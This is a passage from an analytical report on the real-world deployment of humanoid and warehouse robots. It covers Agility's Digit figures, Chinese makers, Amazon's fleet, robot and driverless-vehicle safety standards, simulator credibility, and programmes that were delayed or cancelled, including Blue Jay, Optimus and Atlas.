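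New Market Pitch estimates that Digit's output at GXO was 13 to 20 totes an hour, about a quarter of its speed at the trade show. But the estimate depends on how long the robots worked each day. If they worked one eight-hour shift on weekdays, the site's output would have been about 36 totes an hour. Digit may also have spent part of its time waiting for totes to arrive, so a low hourly figure would not mean that the robot itself is slow.

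**Reliability.** Under the rule of three, it takes 30,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. GXO's Digit robots have handled more than three times that many totes, so the site could provide good evidence of Digit's reliability. But the published total doesn't show how many totes the robots dropped or how often someone had to help. New Market Pitch notes that Agility discloses neither its robots' uptime nor the average time between failures.

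**Operating hours.** Agility reported its 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites in a filing with the US stock market regulator. Crowe (2026) examined the filing in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*. About 32 full-time workers would work that many hours in a year. New Market Pitch estimates the fleet at roughly 75 robots, with a plausible range of 40 to 150. If 75 robots shared the hours equally, each would have worked fewer than 900 hours, less than half a year of full-time work.

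The same filing shows net sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. Agility plans to rent out its next model, Digit 5, for about $8,500 a month. At that price, $1.8 million would rent about 18 robots for a year. The comparison is rough, because customers may pay less for the current model and some of the revenue may have come from other fees. Still, it suggests that customers were not yet paying full rent for many of the robots at their sites in 2025.

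Agility also cites more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5. According to GeekWire, the orders come from one unnamed customer's three-year contract for 1,000 robots and depend on Agility meeting certain milestones. The figure roughly equals the rent on 1,000 robots over three years, so it measures work that Digit may do in the future.

**Battery time.** The current Digit runs for about four hours per charge and, according to New Market Pitch, spends an hour charging for every two hours of work. That limits it to 16 working hours a day. Digit 5 is meant to run for 90 minutes and recharge in nine minutes, which Agility says could allow more than 20 productive hours a day.

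At $8,500 a month, a robot that works a single weekday shift costs the customer about $49 an hour, while one that works 20 hours every day costs about $14. The lower rate also requires a site with enough totes to move at night and on weekends.

**Supervision.** Digit can't detect people, so its customers keep it in a cage or a separate area. At Schaeffler's plant it works behind Plexiglas, and an Agility contractor supervises it on site. Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst told investors that upcoming versions will be able to work alongside people (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*).

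New Market Pitch estimates that replacing one worker takes about 1.5 robots, to allow for charging, and a human supervisor. If that is right, the customer saves no labour until one supervisor can oversee several robots. New Market Pitch also appears to assume that Digit works as fast as a person, which cannot be confirmed from the tote count.

Agility trains some of Digit's perception and movement in tens of thousands of simulated scenarios at once. It also uses conventional control software and demonstrations by people who steer the robot remotely. MoveTheNeedle.news reports this mixture but not how much of the training each method provides.

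In testimony to the US Senate Commerce Committee, Agility said that before recent advances in AI, a skilled engineer needed many months to develop a new application for its robot, Digit. Shortening that development would help most when a customer wants Digit to do something new, and less when the customer wants the same tote work but the site still needs a cage, connections to its other machines and trained staff.

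Agility's filing lets outsiders compare the company's announcements with its audited revenue. They cannot yet do this for Figure, which has put humanoids to work at a BMW plant, or 1X, which makes a home robot called NEO. Crowe points out that Figure, 1X and Apptronik have not published their accounts because they are still private companies.

### AgiBot, UBTECH and Galbot in Chinese factories

AgiBot shipped about 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than any other company. Its X2 robots are popular with Chinese companies that rent out performers. Counterpoint also reports groups of AgiBot's G2 robots on production lines at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson, which makes car parts. It doesn't give the number of robots at either company, or the robots' hours, speed or interventions.

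In a sponsored headline next to Crowe's article, AgiBot advertised that six G2 robots completed 1,730 tasks in a 24-hour trial at a Shanghai convenience store. If all six worked throughout, each completed a task about every five minutes. That could be quick for restocking a shelf or very slow for handing over a drink, so the rate is hard to judge without a description of the tasks.

UBTECH delivered about 1,000 humanoids in the same half-year, mostly to car and electronics manufacturers. If nearly all of them went to factories, UBTECH supplied about a third of Counterpoint's manufacturing total. The company has raised its 2026 target for its Walker S robots to 5,000. To reach that, it would have to deliver at least 4,000 in the second half of the year.

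Galbot, which shipped over 1,100 humanoids, announced in March that it had successfully tested robots on production lines at the battery maker CATL. If Galbot sold those robots to the plant, they would count as manufacturing shipments, even though this was a test rather than routine production.

Counterpoint does not report how much of the training was done in simulation for any of the three. It says that Galbot has developed vision-language-action models for industrial work and that AgiBot runs a platform for collecting and preparing robot data.

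### Amazon's million robots

Amazon bought the warehouse robot maker Kiva in 2012 and announced its millionth deployed robot in 2025, when it had robots in over 300 facilities. A million robots is about 26 times the number of humanoids that Counterpoint counted in the first nine months of 2026. Most of Amazon's robots travel on wheels and move goods around the building, so they don't have to balance or grasp unfamiliar objects.

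A learned model called DeepFleet now helps direct this fleet by predicting where robots will get in each other's way. Amazon expected it to make the robots' travel 10% more efficient. According to Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*, Amazon trained it on millions of hours of data from its own warehouses. Amazon could collect that much data only because it already had a large fleet. Goldberg recommends the same order for robots that handle objects, which is to deploy a simple machine first and then learn from its work.

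Amazon also has a newer, more general model for robots, FAR-1, which reportedly runs on about 500 machines, or about one in 2,000 of its fleet. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) reports that, in Amazon's own evaluations, FAR-1 did better on some visual tasks than several other models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Those results measure how well the model interprets images, and a robot that interprets an image correctly can still drop the object it picks up.

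A 10% improvement in travel across a million simple robots could affect Amazon's costs this year more than 500 advanced robots do. The advanced robots are more useful as a test of whether robots can take over work that wheeled machines cannot do.

### Uncounted help and abandoned pilots

Companies have no common definition of an intervention. Suppose a warehouse robot does 500 jobs in a shift. A technician restarts it twice, a remote employee chooses where it should grip five times, and a worker straightens 20 crooked bins before it reaches them. If the robot's maker counts only restarts, it can report that 99.6% of jobs needed no help. If it counts all three kinds of help, the figure is 94.6%. A customer who needs 96% to break even would lose money if they relied on the first figure and bought the robot.

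Published operating hours are ambiguous too. They may include time the robot spends waiting for work, and a company can combine hours from pilots with hours from paid service. Agility's 65,000 hours cover several kinds of customer site, so they do not show how much of that time Digit spent on work a customer relied on.

Such figures can look better supported than they are, because trade publications, investors and market researchers may all quote the same number from one company. The tote count at least comes from GXO, the customer, though GXO also has an interest in presenting its project as a success. Stock market filings are more reliable because a company can face legal action for misleading investors, but they mainly cover finances. Agility and Unitree both listed their shares in 2026, so outsiders should be able to follow their revenue, even if neither company publishes data on interventions.

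Pilots that fail may leave no record. Companies have good reason to announce new trials but little reason to announce when they end, so a list of announced pilots can keep growing while robots are leaving the sites. Amazon has been testing Digit since 2023 without publishing results, which could mean slow progress, disappointing performance or ordinary secrecy. Amazon was more open about Blue Jay, a system of several robotic arms. Four months after the launch, it added a note to its original announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), to report that it had stopped using the system in its operations.

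## Safety rules and how far they accept simulated tests

A maker usually has to show that its robot is safe before the robot may work near people or drive on public roads. The UN's first rules for driverless vehicles, from June 2026, accept simulated tests as evidence if the developer can show that the simulator is credible. For factory robots, the evidence is mainly protective hardware, calculated failure rates and physical measurements. No finished international standard covers factory robots that have to balance to stay upright, which is one reason humanoids such as Digit still work behind barriers.

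### Standards for factory and service robots

Most robot safety standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They are voluntary, but customers and regulators often use them to judge whether a machine is safe. The main standard for factories is ISO 10218. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), treats the robot as an "incomplete machine" because the danger also depends on the tool it holds and where it works. The second part covers installation, so a robot that meets the first part still needs a safety assessment at each site.

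The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 divides robots into two classes, with different requirements for the safety functions of their control systems. It also specifies how to test the maximum force of a Class I robot's arm and now includes requirements for robots that share a task with people, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. A simulated collision can help a designer prepare for the force test, but the result has to come from the physical arm.

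Service robots, which work outside industry, have their own standard, ISO 13482. A revision is due to replace the 2014 edition, but ISO's catalogue entry for the draft, *Robotics* (2024), still listed it as unpublished in spring 2026.

None of these standards fully covers a walking robot in a factory. A proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, describes this gap and calls for a new standard, which became the draft ISO 25785-1.

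| Standard | What it covers | Status in 2026 | Does it cover a walking factory robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | New edition since 2025 | Not the risks of moving around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | In use | No, it excludes robots that balance |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | 2014 edition in use, revision under way | No, it excludes industrial settings |
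| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance | Committee draft | Yes |

The draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, applies to any robot that "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether it has legs or balances on wheels. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. In mid-2026 the committee was still consulting on the draft, and a second part, on installing these robots, had not yet followed. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version that began in January 2026.

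European law will change before that work is finished, when the EU Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive in January 2027. The regulation requires an outside body to assess machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this includes a neural network that stops learning before sale. If a maker follows a standard the EU has officially recognised, its machine is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Without such a standard for walking robots, the maker has to show directly that its robot meets those requirements.

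### Why a walking robot cannot simply switch off

Engineers usually make a machine safe by cutting its power. This works for an industrial arm bolted to the floor, because its brakes lock and hold it in place, but a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power.

Suddenly cutting power to a two-legged robot can make it fall and injure someone. Digit is about 1.75 metres tall and weighs about 65 kilograms. If its joints locked while it was leaning by five degrees, it would topple like a pole and hit the floor in about a second and a quarter, with its head moving at roughly 7 metres per second. If the joints went limp, it would collapse sooner but closer to its feet. European law requires an emergency stop to act quickly without creating additional risks, and a sudden power cut would not meet that requirement.

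Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that an early safety controller sat outside the company's robot Digit, and that Digit fell if communication failed. Agility then put a separate safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that this stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling, whereas an ordinary category 0 emergency stop cuts the power immediately.

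A walking robot must keep balancing during a category 1 stop, so it depends on its balance software in an emergency, when that software may itself have failed. A fixed arm doesn't have this problem, because a simple circuit can cut its power even if the main software has failed completely.

Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit's safety computer meets "performance level d", which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate through operation alone would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, about 46 times what Agility's fleet had logged by September 2026. Engineers instead calculate the rate from component failure rates and how the circuits detect faults. A simulation of Digit's walking does not provide these inputs, but it can help engineers find situations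 in which a controlled stop would still end in a fall.

Digit 5, the next model, also has to recognise people, and a neural network that does this has no component failure rate to look up. Agility is contributing to another standard, ISO/IEC TS 22440, on AI in safety functions. The standard calls for makers to measure how often such a network fails and to keep monitoring it after deployment in case its performance drifts.

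### How barriers limit the work

Agility considered even the improved stop insufficient to protect people nearby, so it has put every deployed Digit behind barriers. Barriers suit jobs where goods arrive and leave at fixed points, such as moving totes to a conveyor, but they rule out most jobs where the robot would have to share an aisle with workers, however well it walks and grasps.

Barriers also make a large fleet impractical. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that "you cannot put 150 robots into a warehouse" if each needs plexiglass walls of 10 by 20. If he meant feet, 150 enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet of floor.

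Digit 5 should work without them. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the robot moves away, stops or sits down when it detects someone. It can stay seated without power. Agility calls this approach "cooperative safety", but the robot still keeps a safe distance from people rather than working in contact with them.

The distance a robot must keep from people depends on how long it takes to become safe. A common rule for placing safety sensors assumes that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second. In an invented example, a fixed arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop and a humanoid needs two seconds to sit. The person would walk about half a metre before the arm stopped and 3.2 metres before the humanoid sat, and the humanoid might also have been moving towards them. In a busy aisle, a robot that sits down whenever someone comes that close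 might get little done.

Agility has also brought in FORT Robotics to add safety measures outside the robot. According to *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026), these include a handheld stop control and systems that give Digit information its own sensors don't provide. Digit 5, the barrier-free version, is due to ship in 2027, so it has no record with customers yet.

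Agility expects to need still more evidence for shops and homes. A factory can train its staff and keep visitors away. Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit points out in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) that a home may have children, pets and half-hidden objects. Cass estimates that humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless-car companies in building systems that learn from every failure in use.

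### The UN framework for driverless vehicles

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, after about ten years of work. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* describes two parallel texts, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. The UN Regulation is for countries where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before sale. The Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles.

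Neither text makes driverless cars legal everywhere at once. The UN circulated the first one to governments after 28 July, and they have six months to object (United Nations, 2026), so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. Countries also need to put their own laws in place. In Britain, for example, the government still has to write detailed rules under a 2024 act, according to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*.

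Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft regulation requires a vehicle to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than the average human driver used in Waymo's crash comparisons. The rules set no single pass mark. They rely more on audits, a written safety argument and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

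A developer might have to show that its car responds safely to a child running out from behind a parked van. In simulation, the developer can vary the child's speed, the distance between child and car, and the light over thousands of runs. On a test track, it repeats a few of those runs with a dummy and checks whether the real car brakes as the simulated one did. Driving on public roads shows how the sensors handle ordinary traffic and may reveal situations nobody thought to simulate.

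The developer then writes a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim about the car to its evidence. If the developer claims that the car always leaves room to brake beside parked vans, an assessor can ask which vans and speeds the claim covers and which tests support it. An audit examines the company, including how it would find and correct a fault. After the car goes on sale, the company must keep monitoring it and report safety problems.

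This arrangement replaces the impossibly long road test that Kalra and Paddock calculated with several weaker kinds of evidence, but a developer cannot know in advance how much evidence an authority will want. In September 2026, the UN's experts were still drafting guidance on this to help authorities apply the rules consistently.

### Showing that a simulator is credible

Simulated runs count only if the developer can justify trusting the software that produced them. Under the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, which draw on the same UN work, the developer has to document what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces measurements, whether its code and data are sound, whether its users have the right training, and whether it suits the driving conditions in question. The developer also has to compare simulated results with physical tests.

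In the example of the child, suppose the simulated car stops 1.2 metres short, and track tests show that simulated stopping distances are wrong by up to 0.8 metres. The real car would still have at least 0.4 metres to spare, so the run can count as a pass. A run in which the simulated car stops 0.5 metres short could not, because the real car might hit the child. If all the track tests took place on dry asphalt, neither run would be much evidence of how the car stops in rain, because the error could be larger on a wet road.

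A simulator may therefore be credible for one purpose but useless for another. For example, it might predict braking well but show children always running in a straight line. The re-test of SIMPLER and two other simulators found the same for robot arms. A few track tests are also unlikely to include the rare failures that matter most.

Regulators are also considering simulated tests as an optional alternative to physical tests in other vehicle rules. Participants at a recent workshop reported by GlobalAutoRegs had not yet settled how credible the simulations must be, how to treat uncertainty, or what qualifications assessors need.

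### The United States and California

American carmakers don't need federal approval before selling a car. They certify that it meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA can demand a recall if it turns out to be unsafe. Those standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, and none covers how well software drives. Federal rules therefore let a company decide how much to rely on simulation.

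Many of the standards also assume a human driver. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* says the agency examined 81 of them to see how they apply to new designs. In January 2026 the agency also asked for views on the draft UN rules and how they might relate to future American action. Requirements are generally being reduced. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes continued "regulatory relief" for manufacturers in the first half of the year.

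California is stricter and grants permission in stages. A company needs DMV permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one and then to deploy. It also needs separate permission from the CPUC to charge passengers. The DMV's 2025 proposal for its new rules set a minimum of 50,000 test miles per stage for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, and simulated miles would not replace them.

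Fifty thousand miles is about a thirtieth of the 1.6 million crash-free miles needed to show a lower rate of reported crashes than human drivers. Requiring that many miles can still reveal a car that performs badly. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop would finish them in less than a day, so the mileage alone would hardly delay a large company.

### Whether approval causes the delay

How much time safety rules add depends on when the product would have been ready without them, so it can't be worked out just from what the rules require a maker to demonstrate. The nearest thing to evidence is what happened to similar products under different rules.

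Some rules clearly hold products back in ways that better software could not fix. Until 2026 the EU limited fully automated vehicles to small series, normally 1,500 cars of a type per year, however safe they were. In March of that year it began to lift the limit, but only for cars that park themselves, and Europalov notes that these must pass additional scenario tests. Makers have also feared that a car developed for one country could be blocked in another, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The UN's experts proposed 93 amendments to older vehicle rules to accommodate automated driving.

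The case against blaming approval rules for slow deployment is strongest in the United States. Waymo needed no federal approval and began in Arizona, which required much less than California, yet it took eleven years to offer the public a driverless ride. Cruise had its permits but lost its business after one crash. In June 2024 a UN official told reporters that the hype was fading while work on regulation advanced. The Star (2024) reported that fully autonomous cars were still years away but that international rules could be ready by mid-2026, which they were.

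China's government plans at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), but wants the robots regularly deployed in selected uses by the end of 2026. Chinese makers have shipped tens of thousands of humanoids without waiting for the standards, but most have still gone to entertainment, research and similar uses rather than factories, as one would expect if the robots were not yet reliable enough for factory work.

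Digit's barriers also owe more to the robot's defects than to approval requirements. Earlier versions could not detect people and fell when they lost their connection, so a careful customer would have wanted a barrier even if no rule required one. On this evidence, unreliability delayed both robotaxis in America and humanoids in factories more than approval did.

That could change as the robots improve. If Digit 5 reliably detects people and sits down in time, the main obstacle may be that no standard is finished, rather than that an existing one is too strict. Each customer would then have to decide with its insurer and safety staff how much evidence is enough to remove the walls.

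## Case reports: robot programmes that missed or moved their dates

Robots can be unreliable for many reasons, and some programmes stop for reasons unrelated to reliability. Amazon shelved its Blue Jay warehouse robot three months after unveiling it. Tesla has repeatedly moved its dates for the humanoid Optimus, and several carmakers have taken humanoids off their production lines. The companies, and insiders who spoke to reporters, mostly blame cost, problems with the hands, wear and manufacturing difficulties. None of them mentions a skill that worked in simulation and then failed on the physical robot, although such failures may partly explain the poor accuracy reported from car plants.

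### Blue Jay

Amazon announced Blue Jay, a ceiling-mounted robot, in October 2025. It used several arms to pick items, stow them and gather them into orders at a single station. Amazon said it combined the work of three assembly lines and was already in tests in South Carolina. It could handle about 75% of the types of item stored there, and Amazon called it "core technology" for its same-day delivery sites, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026).

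According to the announcement, Amazon's engineers worked through dozens of prototypes using digital twins, which are simulations of a particular machine or building. Amazon reported that Blue Jay went from concept to production in just over a year, compared with three years or more for the earlier robots Robin, Cardinal and Sparrow. The company also credited advances in AI, and the robots do different jobs, so it is unclear how much simulation shortened development.

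Amazon halted Blue Jay in January 2026 and moved the project's staff to other robots. People familiar with the project told Business Insider that the robot was too costly, too complex to manufacture and hard to put into use. An Amazon spokesperson quoted in TechSpot's *Amazon quietly cancels Blue Jay warehouse robot months after debut* cited no fault, saying only that the company is "always experimenting".

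Amazon's claim used the word "production", but TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project* reports that Amazon later described Blue Jay as a prototype, which its earlier announcements had not made clear. BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation* describes the three years for Robin and Sparrow as the time from idea to operation. If that is right, Amazon compared the time it took to get a prototype into testing with the time it took to get Robin and Sparrow into regular use. Blue Jay only reached a pilot, and Amazon doesn't seem to have announced a date for wider use, so it cancelled the robot without strictly missing a deadline.

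The 75% figure gives some idea of why a working pilot can still be hard to fit into a warehouse. If customers bought every type of item equally often, Blue Jay could have completed only about 42% of three-item orders (0.75³) and 24% of five-item orders without help. The true shares would be higher if the items it could handle were the more popular ones. Either way, each site would still have needed people or other machines to handle the remaining items, and a way to combine the parts of a split order.

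Amazon was also changing its warehouses. It had designed Blue Jay for a large, highly automated type of site known internally as the Local Vending Machine. It is now moving to a design called Orbital, which combines smaller units to suit different buildings, and does not expect to open the first one before 2027. Some of Blue Jay's technology will go into Flex Cell, a system that stands on the floor. A digital twin can show whether several arms will collide above a conveyor, but it cannot predict changes in the company's warehouse plans.

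Simulation may still have saved Amazon money. If the manufacturing problems became clear only once the hardware existed, a three-year design phase would have revealed them about two years later, after much more spending. In that case, faster design let Amazon cancel the project earlier, but it did not bring a robot into use any sooner. Amazon's scientists did not treat simulation as sufficient. Aaron Parness, a director of applied science at Amazon Robotics, said around the launch that the winning systems would be "the ones that learn from contact", according to Inside Retail.

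### Optimus

Elon Musk announced Optimus in August 2021 and expected a prototype in 2022. Tesla met this first target when it showed one in September 2022. In July 2024 Musk wrote on X that Tesla would have useful robots in low production for its own use in 2025 and, "hopefully", in high production for other companies in 2026.

Tesla's production targets then grew. Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that the company aimed to produce several thousand robots that year. Two months later Musk told staff about plans for ten "legions" of them in 2026 (Fortune, 2025), or roughly 50,000 robots, since a Roman legion had about 5,000 soldiers. The promise was more modest by November, when Molla's *The wildest stuff Elon Musk said at Tesla’s shareholder meeting* listed Optimus among three products due to enter production in 2026. In January 2026 Musk warned that the early rollout would be "agonizingly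 slow" (Fortune, 2026).

| When Musk or Tesla set it | Target | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Met |
| July 2024 | High production for other companies in 2026 | Missed, with no outside deliveries expected until late 2027 |
| January 2025 | Several thousand robots built in 2025 | Missed, at least for robots good enough to sell |
| March 2025 | About 50,000 robots in 2026 | Almost certainly missed, though Tesla publishes no output figures |
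| November 2025 | Start of production in 2026 | Met |
| October 2026 | First outside deliveries around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| November 2026 | Multi-step household chores without help within 12 to 18 months | Not yet due |

Tesla met its targets for showing a prototype and starting a production line, but missed those for making robots in quantity and supplying them to other companies. Several of the targets concern manufacturing rather than the work the robots do, so building 5,000 humanoids on time would not show that there was useful work for them.

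On 21 October 2026, Tesla announced the start of Optimus production at its plant in Fremont, California. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, reports that these robots were Tesla's first production-quality humanoids. Tesla did not disclose how many it had built, or any orders or revenue. On the same day, Musk estimated that deliveries to other companies would begin around the end of 2027 and told investors not to expect large sales that year. A target of 20,000 robots a week was at least another year away. That rate is about a million a year, the full capacity planned for the Fremont line.

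Musk's forecasts for homes are less settled. The chores promise comes from a video interview that 钛媒体's *车企造机器人，鸿沟比想象的大* describes. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said that a useful robot made at scale should arrive around the fourth quarter of 2027. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports a remark that Optimus could reach homes in roughly a year. But according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), the first robots outside Tesla will do dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work, and homes will follow as output grows. Both can be right only if homes get the robot at about the same time as the first factories outside Tesla.

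Explaining the delays, Musk told investors in October that Optimus still needed better AI, more reliable mechanics and a longer working life. Most of the mechanical and electrical design was settled, but the hands were not, because they need custom gears and a compact, durable structure. *特斯拉股东会实录* (史, 2026) reports that Musk said at the December meeting that it was relatively easy to build a robot for a demonstration, and much harder to make one that works for long periods without engineers looking after it. A robot's hand has to be dexterous and withstand wear without the human hand's ability to repair itself.

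Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk said that output would depend on whichever part was in shortest supply. Having so many parts also makes reliability difficult. If each part failed once in a million hours on average, and any failure stopped the robot, it would stop about once every 100 hours. Real robots do better than this because many of their parts are screws and covers, but a hand has many small moving parts exposed to loads and knocks.

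Tesla is also designing the machines that will make the gears. Musk said some of the new methods were more than ten times as efficient as existing ones while holding tolerances of a few thousandths of a millimetre. Simulation can help engineers choose the shape of a gear tooth, but it can't supply the machine tools or show for certain how worn the tooth will be after 5,000 hours of work.

**Practice on physical robots.** Tesla's training plan suggests that it does not expect simulation to be enough. In what it calls the Optimus Academy, 10,000 to 20,000 robots will practise tasks repeatedly, starting from human data and then using reinforcement learning in both simulation and reality. Tesla's other data sources include recordings of factory workers, demonstrations by trained staff and videos from the internet.

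Using real robots is an expensive way to collect hours of practice. In NVIDIA's test with the cabinet drawer, eight graphics processors generated experience as fast as about 32,000 real robot arms would. Twenty thousand Optimus robots working without a break would generate less. If each one cost as much to make as Tesla's Cybercab sells for, about $30,000, the Academy's robots would cost $300 million to $600 million. Tesla presumably considers an hour of real contact worth far more than a simulated one. The robots will also show which parts wear out first, and Tesla has to start up its factory anyway, so the plan doesn't only reflect its view of simulation.

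With the Academy, one delay can also cause another. If a shortage of hands holds back production, fewer robots can practise, and the AI improves more slowly. A developer that trained entirely in simulation would avoid this problem, provided the skills transferred.

### Atlas

Hyundai Motor Group, which bought control of Boston Dynamics in 2021, has set later dates for the humanoid Atlas. It showed the production version in January 2026. The robot is due to start work at Hyundai's car plant in Georgia in 2028, sorting parts into the order the assembly line needs. *보스턴다이나믹스 IPO 속도 조절…현대차, 아틀라스 ‘3만대 양산’ 먼저* (송, 2026) reports that Atlas should move on to more complex jobs, such as assembling parts, from 2030.

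Hyundai's 2028 date for Atlas's plant work is still more than a year away, though news about Boston Dynamics' shares can make the programme look late. KSL's *IPO for humanoid robot maker Boston Dynamics unlikely in 2027, executive says*, which carries a Reuters report from September 2026, quotes an unnamed Hyundai executive saying that a stock market listing in 2027 "won't be easy". Boston Dynamics had yet to deploy Atlas at scale and was still making losses. But 송 points out that Hyundai had never announced a date for the listing, so it had nothing to postpone. Neither report describes an earlier date for plant work that Hyundai missed.

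Accounts of the manufacturing plan conflict. Reuters wrote that Hyundai wants a factory that can build 30,000 robots a year by 2028. In an April interview, Hyundai's chair, Euisun Chung, gave 2030 as the date for producing up to 30,000 a year. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes the factory as already built. The first two accounts can both be true, since a factory may need two years to reach full output. But a journalist who checks Hyundai against the wrong date could wrongly report a delay.

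Before sending Atlas to the production line, Hyundai trains it in a building at the Georgia site that opened in September 2026. The rooms contain car bodies, parts shelves and workbenches arranged much as they are in the plant, and Atlas practises lifting wheels and carrying parts between them. Like a digital twin, this physical copy of the workplace lets the robot make mistakes without stopping production. Boston Dynamics argues that Atlas must gain experience outside the laboratory, and has not said how much of the training it does in simulation.

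Hyundai's schedule allows at least 15 months between the opening of that building and the first plant work, and about two more years before assembly. Some analysts still consider the targets ambitious. Kim Hyun-su, a fund manager, told Reuters that making a robot dance is not difficult, but getting one to carry heavy loads and take part in manufacturing is hard. An analyst at Meritz Securities expects a listing in 2029 or 2030 because Hyundai first has to collect a lot of data from working robots.

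A later deployment date is more likely to hold, but the owner has to cover losses for longer. Boston Dynamics lost 528 billion won (about $390 million) in 2025 and nearly 1.8 trillion won over five years. It has cut the cost of some Atlas components by 60 to 80% while preparing them for mass production. This is ordinary manufacturing engineering and would have taken time however the robot was trained.

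### Humanoids in car plants

Chinese carmakers scaled back their plans for humanoid robots in 2026. *China's Automakers Scale Back Humanoid Robot Ambitions as Reality Bites* (An, Zhai and Ding, 2026) reports that high costs and poor performance had undermined efforts to put humanoids on assembly lines. According to a digest published with the article, Geely, Xiaomi, Changan and GAC, as well as BMW in the United States, trialled the robots and then removed them from their production lines because of cost, low efficiency, poor accuracy and rapid wear. Carmakers now plan to use humanoids in showrooms or for simpler jobs alongside people, such as sorting parts.

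The digest is AI-generated and may generalise too much. Xiaomi's trial, for example, was still running in September, according to 虎嗅网's *造车的人，造手机的人，和造机器人的人* (2026). The digest also gives no deadlines that the carmakers missed. They reduced what they wanted from the robots, which a company can do without announcing a delay.

Car plants had looked like a good place to start using humanoids. Machines already do almost all the stamping, welding and painting, but final assembly still depends on people, because every change to a car means costly changes to fixed machinery. A humanoid could in principle learn the new task instead. But it also competes with very good conventional robots. Zhou Jun, who heads smart manufacturing at Geely, said that an industrial robot that lifts 270 kilograms costs a fraction of the price of a humanoid and runs for an average of 80,000 to 100,000 hours (at least nine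 years of non-stop work) between failures.

Xiaomi has published the most detailed results. Its humanoids fit self-tapping nuts on both sides of a part, at a station that must complete each cycle in 76 seconds. In March 2026 they worked for three hours without help and succeeded 90.2% of the time. By July their success rate was 98%, compared with about 99% for human workers. Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) gives a rate of 90% for two other jobs, sorting console covers and folding bins.

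If each 76-second cycle counts as one attempt, the station makes about 380 attempts in an eight-hour shift. The robots would have failed 37 times a shift in March and about eight times in July, while a person would have failed four times. The failure rate fell almost fivefold in those four months, and at that pace it would have halved again by September. But late that month 虎嗅网 wrote that nobody knew how long the last percentage point would take. The remaining kinds of failure are rarer, so engineers see fewer examples of each.

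The robots did much worse on longer jobs. Xiaomi's figures compare the robots' efficiency with a person's and come from fixed stations with clearly defined tasks.

| Length of task | Robot's efficiency compared with a person's |
|---|---|
| 3 to 5 seconds | 70 to 80% |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 60 to 70% |
| Over a minute | about 30% |

This is roughly what one would expect if every extra step can go wrong and each recovery takes time. A robot's speed also greatly affects how long it takes to earn back its price. The same article puts the full price of one of UBTECH's industrial humanoids at about 500,000 yuan, or two years' pay for a worker in a developed country. If such a robot worked at 30% of a person's speed for three shifts a day, it would do 90% of one worker's job and take over two years to earn back its price. At 75% of a person's speed, it would take about 11 months. Neither estimate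 includes charging, repairs or the people who help the robot, and payback takes longer where wages are lower, as in China. Better training could therefore make a robot affordable even if its motors cost the same.

Trials in a carmaker's own plant are also weak evidence that anyone else would buy the robot. 虎嗅网 notes that Dongfeng, Xiaomi and XPeng were all testing at their own sites, where managers tolerate mistakes and the robot unit doesn't depend on being paid. Dongfeng still planned to start trial production with a humanoid in October 2026 and wanted it to match human workers by the end of 2027.

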